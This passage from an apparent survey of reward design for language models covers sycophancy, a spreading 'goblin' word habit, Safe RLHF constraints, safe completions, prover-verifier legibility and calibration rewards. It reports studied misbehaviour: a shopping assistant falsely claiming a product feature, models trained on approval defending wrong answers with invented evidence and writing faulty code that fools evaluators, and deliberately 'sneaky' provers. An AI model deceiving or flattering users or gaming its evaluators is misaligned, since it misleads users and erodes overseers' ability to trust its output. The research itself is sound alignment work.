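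The timing of feedback also matters. In simulations for *RLHS* (2025), a shopping assistant trained on immediate satisfaction earned steadily higher ratings while its true usefulness fell below zero. For example, it learned to claim falsely that a product had the 8K resolution a customer wanted. Feedback given with hindsight greatly reduced the problem. This supports OpenAI's stated plan to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, though long-term outcomes are harder to measure than clicks.

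A model can be sycophantic before it is trained on user feedback. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had not yet been trained as assistants already leaned towards an answer suggested in the prompt. They rarely dropped a correct answer just because the user objected, but every version with later training did so more often.

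### Sycophancy as its own component

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy in conversations like those in ChatGPT and used the score as a separate part of the reward. On an offline test where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users of the fast model and 75% less common for paying users. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the new part of the reward.

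Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement with mistakes. In the example above, this penalty is 1 point for each agreeing answer, which exactly cancels the bonus and keeps agreement at 20%. The penalty requires a program that reliably detects agreement, and a model may learn to exploit that program's errors. For example, it may learn to endorse a false claim by leaving out the evidence against it.

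### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger side effect. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company checked it for verbal habits. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time, but mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4.

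That increase led OpenAI to the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles users could choose. In its system prompt, OpenAI asked for a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore used the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

The prompt explained only part of this, so OpenAI looked at the rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers written during training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This percentage measures how widespread the bias was, not how much it raised the scores.

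OpenAI had applied this reward only to answers written with the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in answers written without it. The company found that creature words increased during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The same network writes both kinds of answer, so training that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others.

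Reusing training data could then spread the habit. The Nerdy reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often during training. Some of its answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. A model trained on these examples could pick up the habit without receiving the Nerdy reward, and its own answers could supply more examples. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further checks identified similar habits involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

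OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy setting, but it used these words more than GPT-5.4 did outside the Nerdy setting, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress them.

The evidence for a specific cause is much stronger here than for GPT-4o, because OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks and found one reward that consistently favoured the habit. OpenAI has not published a training run without that reward or without the reused examples, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

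### Why the two faults need different remedies

The thumbs ratings conflicted with OpenAI's other rewards on how to answer users. A designer can try to correct this kind of fault by lowering a weight or adding an opposing component, as OpenAI did with sycophancy in GPT-5.

The Nerdy reward was gated to count only when the prompt asked for that personality, but the gate couldn't keep what the model learned from affecting other answers. Once the fine-tuning data contained mentions of goblins, setting the reward's weight to zero would not have removed them. To catch such a habit early, developers have to measure behaviour in settings where the reward doesn't apply and check generated answers before reusing them as training data.

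Mentions of goblins are also much easier to find than flattery, because a program can count the word. Agreement is sycophantic only when the user is wrong or the praise is undeserved, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues had to judge whether each user's claim was valid before grading the reply. OpenAI compared the rewards for answers with and without a habit, and this method could still work for sycophancy if the answers came in matched sets, like the agreeing and correcting answers that Shapira's group generated. Developers could run that comparison on a new reward before training a model on it.

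## Helpfulness and safety combined by sum, constraint or product

A chatbot can avoid harm by refusing every request, or please every user by helping even those who want to hurt someone. Developers therefore often train chatbots on separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They can add the two scores, maximise one while keeping the other within a limit, or multiply them. These methods differ most in how they treat an answer that is both very helpful and harmful.

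### Seven fixed weights

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) compared a weighted sum with a constraint. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and those predictions serve as the reward for training the model. For each pair of answers, crowdworkers judged which was more helpful, ignoring any harm, and separately which was more harmful. They also labelled each answer as safe or harmful, using a list of 14 kinds of harm. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when giving a single overall preference.

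One model learned from these judgments to give each answer a helpfulness score R. Another, the cost model, learned to give it a harm score C, which is meant to be positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones. The weighted sum is

score = R − v × C

The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, with the weight v set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared the answers with those of the original model. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 made the model more helpful but less safe, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the constrained version still improved more.

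### A weight that adjusts itself

For the constrained version, Dai and colleagues replaced the weight v with a limit d on average harm, much as Kim and colleagues did with the penalties on walking robots:

maximise average R, provided that average C ≤ d

Training still uses a weighted sum, R − λC, but the weight λ now changes along the way. This weight is the Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm updates it with the rule

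ln λ(new) = ln λ + α × λ × (average C − d)

α sets how quickly the weight λ changes. If average harm is above the limit, the bracket is positive and λ rises, and if it is below, λ falls. λ never reaches zero because the rule updates its logarithm. The table shows three updates from a starting weight of 1, with α at 0.04, the value used in the later rounds of the study.

| Average harm | λ before | λ after |
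|---|---|---|
| 5 above the limit | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| 2 above the limit | 1.22 | 1.35 |
| 3 below the limit | 1.35 | 1.15 |

Harm therefore counts for more while the model is breaking the limit, and helpfulness counts for more once it is within the limit.

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this training. Crowdworkers judged 53% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.5% after the third round. Human evaluators' ratings imply that the final model would win about 89% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. These improvements can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because from the second round the researchers also attacked the model and added the successful attacks to the training prompts.

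### The weight behind a limit

Setting a limit may seem quite different from setting a weight, but the two can lead to the same policy. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, analyse the same idealised training as Shapira and colleagues, which penalises the policy for moving away from the original model. With R − λC as the reward and a weight of 1 on the penalty, it gives

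new probability ∝ old probability × exp(R − λC)

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in two ways and starts by using each half the time. The detailed answer scores 3 for helpfulness and 4 for harm, and the cautious answer scores 1 for helpfulness and −4 for harm.

| Weight on harm (λ) | Share of detailed answers | Average harm | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 3.0 | 2.76 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0 | 2.00 |
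| 0.493 | 12.5% | −3.0 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.2% | −4.0 | 1.00 |

If average harm is limited to 0, the right weight λ is 0.25. A smaller weight lets harm exceed the limit, and a larger one sacrifices helpfulness unnecessarily. Average harm always falls as λ rises, so a program can find the right weight by repeatedly halving the range it searches. Chittepu and colleagues use an economics term for this weight, calling it a shadow price for harm.

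They tested the idea without retraining by generating several answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest R − λC. For a small Llama model, the calculated weight λ was 0.6. As predicted, lower weights broke the limit and higher ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Full training with Safe RLHF still gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety in their tests.

The delivery robot with a minimum average safety of 4, by contrast, needed a particular mixture of two policies. No fixed weight could single out that mixture, because at the weight where the two policies tied, every mixture of them scored the same. The penalty for moving away from the original model removes such ties, so in the idealised chatbot case a designer who knew the right weight could keep it fixed from the start.

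This suggests that a fixed weight closer to the right value might have matched the constraint. Dai and colleagues tried none between 2 and 5, for example. Their choice of judge also adds some doubt, because a judge that confuses helpfulness with harmlessness measures the trade-off between them poorly. When Chittepu and colleagues asked a smaller GPT model to rate the two qualities separately, its ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for dedicated reward and cost models. The clearest advantage of the constraint is that training finds the weight automatically, in one run instead of seven.

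### What a limit on the average allows

The designer still has to choose the limit, and that choice is also a trade-off. In the two-answer example, lowering the limit from 0 to −3 roughly doubles the weight on harm and reduces average helpfulness from 2 to 1.25. Dai and colleagues made the same change after their first round. A harm score of −3 is harder to interpret than a limit like a motor's maximum torque, because it has no everyday meaning.

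A limit of 0 also doesn't mean that every answer is safe. In the example, the model meets it while giving the harmful answer half the time. Even a stricter limit allows an occasional very harmful answer. If 99 answers have a harm score of −4 and one has a score of 90, the average is −3.06, which satisfies a limit of −3. The model can offset one dangerous answer by making harmless answers slightly more cautious.

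Dai and colleagues first required every possible answer to satisfy the constraint. They then constrained only the average, because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every answer to every prompt is safe. Later methods strengthen the guarantee.

### Testing the model before release

A model may also appear to meet a limit by luck, because the algorithm estimates average harm from a sample of answers. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, therefore set some prompts aside for a final test. Their method, HC-RLHF, calculates an upper bound on the model's true average harm:

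upper bound = average harm + t × s / √m

Here s is the standard deviation of the harm scores, m is the number of test prompts, and t depends on how much risk of error the designer accepts. For a 10% risk and a large test, t is about 1.28.

Suppose the limit is 0, the average harm in the test is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 10. With 4,000 prompts, the upper bound is −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3, so the model passes. With 100 prompts, the bound is −0.5 + 1.3 = 0.8, and the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. The designer can then collect more data or go back to the original model. To make the model more likely to pass, training uses a stricter limit that adds a similar margin.

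In 30 trials with a small model and an accepted risk of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. In another experiment, the researchers used each method to train one model at each of five limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12). HC-RLHF met all five, and Safe RLHF met the first three. One run per limit is weak evidence of how often either method fails, but the result is consistent with the purpose of the extra margin.

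The guarantee covers only average harm, as the cost model scores it, on prompts like those in the test. Users who find new ways to phrase harmful requests can invalidate the guarantee. The meaning of the limit is also less clear than in Safe RLHF. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons of which answer was more harmful. Adding 5 to every harm score would leave those comparisons unchanged, so the training does not tie a score of 0 to the boundary between safe and harmful answers.

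### A cost model that reacts to keywords

Safe RLHF's cost model learns from both safe/harmful labels and comparisons between answers. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. Five answers to a prompt provide five labels but ten comparisons. Even if all five answers are safe, the comparisons push the least cautious one towards a higher harm score, which may rise above zero and mark the answer as harmful.

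They also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to sensitive words. One prompt asked how a character in a book could realistically pick a lock. The reply was that the character couldn't do it without a lockpick and should call a locksmith or wait. The cost model rated this harmless reply 0.80 on a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe).

Pandit and colleagues trained a replacement cost model on 2,500 answers labeled safe or unsafe, without comparisons between answers. They tested both cost models on answers to the 450 prompts of XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with innocent ones that sound harmful. On answers from a Safe RLHF model, the new cost model classified 91% correctly and the old one 7%. Dai and colleagues had measured about 86% accuracy for their later cost models on their own test data. The gap between 7% and 86% is so large that it probably reflects differences in the prompts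 and in how each team converted scores into safe or unsafe labels, as well as real errors.

The second change was to the penalty. Pandit and colleagues use a fixed weight that applies only when average harm is above the limit:

score = average R − λ × max(average C − d, 0)

If the weight λ is large enough, exceeding the limit by more than a small amount always lowers the score. For example, if helpfulness lies between 0 and 10 and λ is 100, exceeding the limit by more than 0.1 loses more than 10 points, and helpfulness can add at most 10. The researchers chose a moderate weight by experiment, without calculating what the guarantee would require. Although the title includes the word "certifiable", they state that the limit applies to the average and not to each answer.

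Human evaluators compared the resulting model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, including attempts to trick the models into harmful answers. With ties counted as half a win, the new model won 59% of comparisons on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness. The new model differed from Safe RLHF in both its cost model and its penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Limiting the worst answers

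*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses rare severe failures more directly. Its method sorts the harm scores of the new policy and of the original model from lowest to highest and compares them position by position. If the new policy is at least as safe at every position, it is at least as safe across the whole range of outcomes, not only on average. A designer can also give more weight to the worst positions, for example with conditional value at risk (CVaR), which counts only the most harmful share of answers.

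The training constraint is weaker than this description suggests. It requires the average improvement across all positions to reach a set level, 10 in the experiments, but counts any position where the new policy is worse as zero. Suppose the original model's sorted scores are −2, 0, 2 and 10, and the new policy's are −20, −15, −10 and 15. The improvements are counted as 18, 15, 12 and 0, which average 11.25, so the policy passes although its worst answer has become more harmful. The paper's guarantee applies only if no position gets worse, which the researchers say is typically almost true by the end of training. The CVaR version would not count the improvements in the three safer answers if they fell outside the most harmful share.

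In tests on a small Qwen model, the CVaR version gave safe answers to 97% of prompts, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the model before either kind of training. Its most harmful answers were also less harmful than Safe RLHF's, but its average harm was higher and its answers were less helpful. The version that weighted all positions equally gave safe answers to 92% of prompts, no better than Safe RLHF.

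These percentages come from the cost model Chittepu and colleagues used in training, so they may overstate the improvement. On HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 29% of cases and more harmful in 25%, with ties in the rest. That difference is small compared with the variation between the three training runs.

### Stopping before a score loses its meaning

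Constraints can also keep a reward model from having too much influence. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that as training raises a reward model's score, the quality of the answers first improves, then declines. This effect, called over-optimisation, is a form of Goodhart's law. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied over-optimisation when the reward combines two such scores.

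The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One score compared the wording of each reply with that of a reply written by a person. The other checked whether the two replies had the same purpose, such as asking a question or giving information. The researchers averaged several other measures of the text's wording and variety as a substitute for human judgments of quality.

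In experiments that trained on either score alone, quality rose and then fell. The proxy point is the score at which quality peaked. When training used both scores, the best pair of values differed from the two separate proxy points, because the scores were correlated and training on one also changed the other. A designer who tests each reward model separately can therefore choose the wrong stopping points for the combination.

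Their most successful method keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring each score to equal its value at the joint peak. Each score has its own multiplier, which can range from −1 to 1. If a score is below its target, its multiplier becomes positive and training raises the score. If the score rises above the target, the multiplier can become negative and training lowers it again. Safe RLHF's multiplier is always positive, so it can't reverse direction in this way.

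This method produced better conversations than a fixed weighted sum. The researchers used ten training runs to choose the fixed weights and ten to find the proxy points, which made the comparison fairer. The constrained model's quality was also more stable when they trained for three times as long. A fixed weighting suits a particular length of training, because the scores keep rising and eventually pass the point where they are useful.

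The targets had to be fairly accurate. When they were set 10% too low, quality levelled off early, and when they were set 10% too high, over-optimisation returned. Using the separate proxy points instead of the joint ones also gave worse results. Moskovitz and colleagues later reduced the computation needed by searching for the targets during a single, longer run, though the search sometimes found only a locally best combination.

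Another of their methods maximised the weighted sum but capped each score at its target. It kept the scores below the caps but did worse than the two best methods, probably because training was unstable. Moskovitz and colleagues also note that training with the weights fixed at the multipliers' ideal values isn't guaranteed to solve the constrained problem, and that earlier experiments had failed this way. Adjusting the weights during training may therefore help training as well as saving the designer from searching for good weights.

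All these methods need an independent measure of quality to find the point where a score stops being useful. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise warns that a high score from a reward model isn't enough, and recommends human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests not used in training. The experiment used a small model, two scores and an automatic stand-in for quality, so it shows how over-optimisation of a combined reward can happen, but not how far a current chatbot can safely be trained.

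### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI used a product to train GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward for safety-related prompts as

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. An answer that fully follows OpenAI's content policy scores 1 for safety, a severe violation scores 0, and minor violations fall in between. The table compares this product with an unweighted sum and with a gate that counts helpfulness only if safety is at least 0.5. The scores in the table and the gate's threshold are invented.

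| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, severe violation | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vague answer, slight violation | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| Full answer, fairly serious violation | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Safe answer of little use | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

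The sum scores the severe violation above the vague answer, 1.0 to 0.9, while the product gives the severe violation 0. But the product still scores the fairly serious violation above the safe answer of little use, 0.2 to 0.1. Under a product, doubling helpfulness makes up for halving safety. If the best safe answer has a helpfulness of 0.1, a fully helpful answer scores higher whenever its safety is above 0.1.

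The gate rejects both full answers, but it treats a safety score of 0.5 as no worse than a perfect one. Meta used an early gate of a related kind for Llama 2 (2023), training separate reward models for safety and helpfulness and using a rule to switch between their scores.

A useless refusal, with a helpfulness of 0 and a safety of 1, earns a product of 0, the same as a severe violation. OpenAI's definition of helpfulness is meant to avoid this. A model can score highly by doing what the user asked or by helping indirectly, for example by explaining why it can't give certain details and suggesting a safer way to reach the user's goal. A good refusal then earns much more than 0, as in the last row of the table.

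The product also does little to discourage the policy from risking a safety violation, because the lowest possible reward is zero. Suppose a detailed answer with a helpfulness of 1 is completely safe 70% of the time and a severe violation 30% of the time. Its average reward is 0.7, more than the 0.6 for the refusal with useful alternatives. As with the low collision penalty in Jaeger and colleagues' driving reward, a policy that fails mainly loses the reward it would otherwise have received. Yuan and colleagues say they aim for the model to be as helpful as possible while strictly following the safety policy, but the product encourages this without enforcing it.

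### Safe completions compared with refusals

OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, learned to either fully answer a request or refuse it, depending largely on the user's apparent intent. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. The model fully answered the first, which reads like an engineering exercise, but refused the second, which is more openly about setting something alight. GPT-5 withheld the details even for the first request and instead offered safety standards and help with a checklist for suppliers.

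To test the new training, the researchers used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, divided into benign, malicious and dual-use (could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose). Each model answered every prompt four times. An AI grader marked each answer as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness.

The first experiment compared two versions of a smaller reasoning model, similar to o4-mini, that differed only in their safety training. The version trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others, except that it was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with illegal acts. Its helpfulness score was slightly higher on benign and dual-use prompts and more than one point higher on malicious ones.

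The large gain on malicious prompts partly reflects the rating scale. A bare refusal scores 1, a refusal that adds safety information scores 2, and one that offers suitable alternatives can score 3. The new training rewards these additions directly. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of multiplying the scores, because the new version was also trained on different example answers. Yuan and colleagues did not test a sum or a constraint in place of the product.

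The second comparison was between o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5. GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones, and its safe answers were more helpful for all three kinds of prompt. The two models differ in many ways besides the reward, so this comparison is weaker evidence of the reward's effect than the controlled one.

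Human reviewers largely agreed with the AI grader. They compared answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illegal behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model wrote each answer.

| | Refusal training | Safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Rated more helpful than the other model's answer | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

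The first two columns are the controlled pair, in which the share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third with safe completions. That share fell by half between o3 and GPT-5.

The remaining unsafe answers also tended to be less dangerous. The AI grader rated the harm from each one as negligible, low, moderate or high, and in both comparisons the models trained on safe completions had fewer moderate and high ratings. This is consistent with a reward that falls gradually as violations become more severe, though the new example answers could also have caused it.

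Yuan and colleagues report that, on 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, safe completions left the share of safe answers to these prompts unchanged and raised helpfulness by about half a point.

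## Accuracy combined with explanation and honest reporting

Someone who asks a language model for help often can't check the answer without solving the problem themselves. A clear explanation, a realistic statement of confidence or an admission of failure would help them decide how far to trust the answer. Developers can reward all of these alongside correctness. In some experiments, rewarding clear explanations has reduced accuracy a lot, while rewarding realistic confidence has reduced it very little.

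### Solutions that a weaker model can check

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) studied explanations of grade-school mathematics problems. The researchers first trained a model with a reward that depended only on the final answer. The model became more accurate, but it began to solve each question in several ways, and its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible.

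Contractors then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained model's solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their accuracy fell most on questions the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

To measure clarity so that they could reward it, Kirchner and colleagues used a much smaller language model, the verifier, as a stand-in for a human checker. The larger model, called the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. It was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly in the helpful role, and for incorrect ones that the verifier rated highly in the "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions, which made it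 less likely to miss errors that the old verifier had missed.

The most successful reward compared each solution's verifier score with the average for its group. The table shows, with invented scores, how this reward works in the helpful role.

| Solution | Verifier's score relative to the average | Correct? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | Yes | +2 |
| B | +0.5 | No | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | Yes | −1 |
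| D | −2 | No | −1 |

Any solution that scores below average gets −1, so the correct but unconvincing solution C earns less than the wrong but mildly convincing solution B. Being convincing counts for more than being correct under this reward, which may be one reason the method lost accuracy.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried gating the reward on correctness, so that a correct solution earned its verifier score and a wrong one earned −2. Training went worse with this reward. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions came to differ in style, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to find errors.

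With the first reward, people could check the helpful prover's final solutions about as well as the model's solutions before training. The prover's accuracy also improved, but only half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this lost accuracy a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy at 60% with the first reward and 80% with training for correctness alone.

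A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than that, and a verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to follow. The study covered only one kind of problem and needed known answers to train the verifier. The comparison may also exaggerate the tax, because the researchers could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but easier to read.

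### Answers that convince people without being right

Rewarding only what convinces people causes the opposite problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

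For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was based only on each program's two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually write a few simple tests. People then had three minutes to judge each argument and ten to judge each program.

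| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of more answers after training, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. In the reading task, the trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests that people wrote. The evaluators made at least as much effort as before, since they used the full three minutes for arguments and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

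Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for actual correctness, which for programs meant passing all the tests. Correctness improved, and the remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. Evaluators with more time might have caught more errors, but many people whose ratings train commercial models are also in a hurry.

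### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could turn its working into a readable solution. Kim and Lee tested this idea by training a solver for correctness alone, then training a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, even if it was wrong.

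On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single model trained to be both correct and checkable reached only 22.3%. Separating the tasks may not explain the whole difference, because the single model had no space to reason before writing its solution, which Kim and Lee note could also have lowered its accuracy.

The experiment shows that a model can rewrite solutions for a verifier with almost no loss of accuracy. The translations generally became shorter and better structured, but nobody tested whether people could check them more easily. A translated solution may also be a sound argument for the answer without reflecting how the solver reached it, so it can be enough for checking the answer but not for studying how the model reasons.

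### Checking sentences against Wikipedia

Factual questions pose a different problem, because a response can end with the right answer and still contain false statements. Checking every sentence with another language model is slow when training produces thousands of responses. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, use a cheaper method called CorVer. A small model picks out the subject and object of each sentence, and a program counts how often the two appear near each other in Wikipedia. The count determines a reward for that sentence:

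| Count | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 to 4 | −0.1 |
| 5 to 19 | 0 |
| 20 or more | +0.1 |

The full reward is a weighted sum of the sentence reward, a reward for the correct final answer, and a reward for format and length. The sentence reward applies only to the tokens in the sentence being scored, and the other two apply to the whole response.

The count is a rough proxy for truth. When the researchers checked 700 sentences by hand, 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more. The method also ignores the relation between subject and object, so "Einstein was born in Princeton" would get the same reward as "Einstein worked in Princeton".

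CorVer improved accuracy for all six models on all five question sets, with average gains per model of 4.6 to 11.3 percentage points. These gains combine the effects of all three components, so they don't show how much the sentence reward contributed. In a comparison with four other training methods on four of the models, CorVer had the highest accuracy in 17 of 20 cases. On two of those models, it took less than a fifth of the training time of the most accurate other method.

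The reasoning improved less than the answers. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, average accuracy rose by 7.4 points, but the share of factual claims that an automatic checker found to be supported rose by only 1.3 points, from 83.7% to 85.0%.

The reward could also encourage vagueness, because a sentence with no usable subject and object earns 0, which is more than a true statement about an obscure topic earns. This didn't seem to happen with the Llama model, whose responses contained slightly more factual claims after training. But Fan and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model sometimes wrote about familiar background facts instead of the one the question asked for, as might be expected from a reward that favours well-known pairs.

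### A reward for realistic confidence

If the reward counts only correct answers, a model loses nothing by guessing and sounding sure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model to state its confidence after each answer and subtract a penalty for unrealistic confidence. Their method is called RLCR, and its reward is

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared difference is the Brier score, a measure of forecasting accuracy published in 1950.

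A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best to state the true probability as its confidence. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. The table gives the expected reward for two possible answers to the same question.

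| Chance that the answer is right | Stated confidence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | −0.40 |

Accuracy and realistic confidence therefore don't conflict under this reward, unlike accuracy and brevity under many length rewards for reasoning models. But this depends on the weights. If the reward were the Brier penalty alone, the model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would average −0.24 at best.

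The same problem appears if the penalty has a larger weight than correctness. With a weight of 2, an answer with a 40% chance of being right would average 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. With a weight of 1 or less, the answer most likely to be right always has the highest average score.

The type of penalty also matters. Under the logarithmic score, another standard measure, the best confidence to state is also the true probability, but the penalty has no upper limit. Combined with the reward for correctness, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so a deliberately wrong answer would again score higher. Lowering the weight on this penalty would help for such an answer, but not for answers with a very small chance of being right.

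Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers. They also tested the trained models on six other question sets.

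| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point on the questions used for training, but made the model's stated confidence far more realistic. In mathematics, accuracy was almost the same with RLCR (72.7%) as with training for correctness only (72.9%), and the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. Using a second model to estimate confidence worked equally well in mathematics, but it required training and running two large models.

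The RLCR model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, and this analysis, rather than the reward, could have caused the improvement. Damani and colleagues tested this by asking the model trained only for correctness to write the same analysis, and its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose only to 0.09. Most of the benefit therefore came from the reward. Skipping the analysis also cut the average response from 249 to 113 tokens, so rewarding short answers might lead the model to drop the analysis and lose some calibration.

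On unfamiliar questions, the model's stated confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average (an error of 0.21). The model could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. The formula gives the most reward, on average, when the model reports its confidence honestly, but the model still has to learn how likely it is to be right.

### Confessions with their own reward

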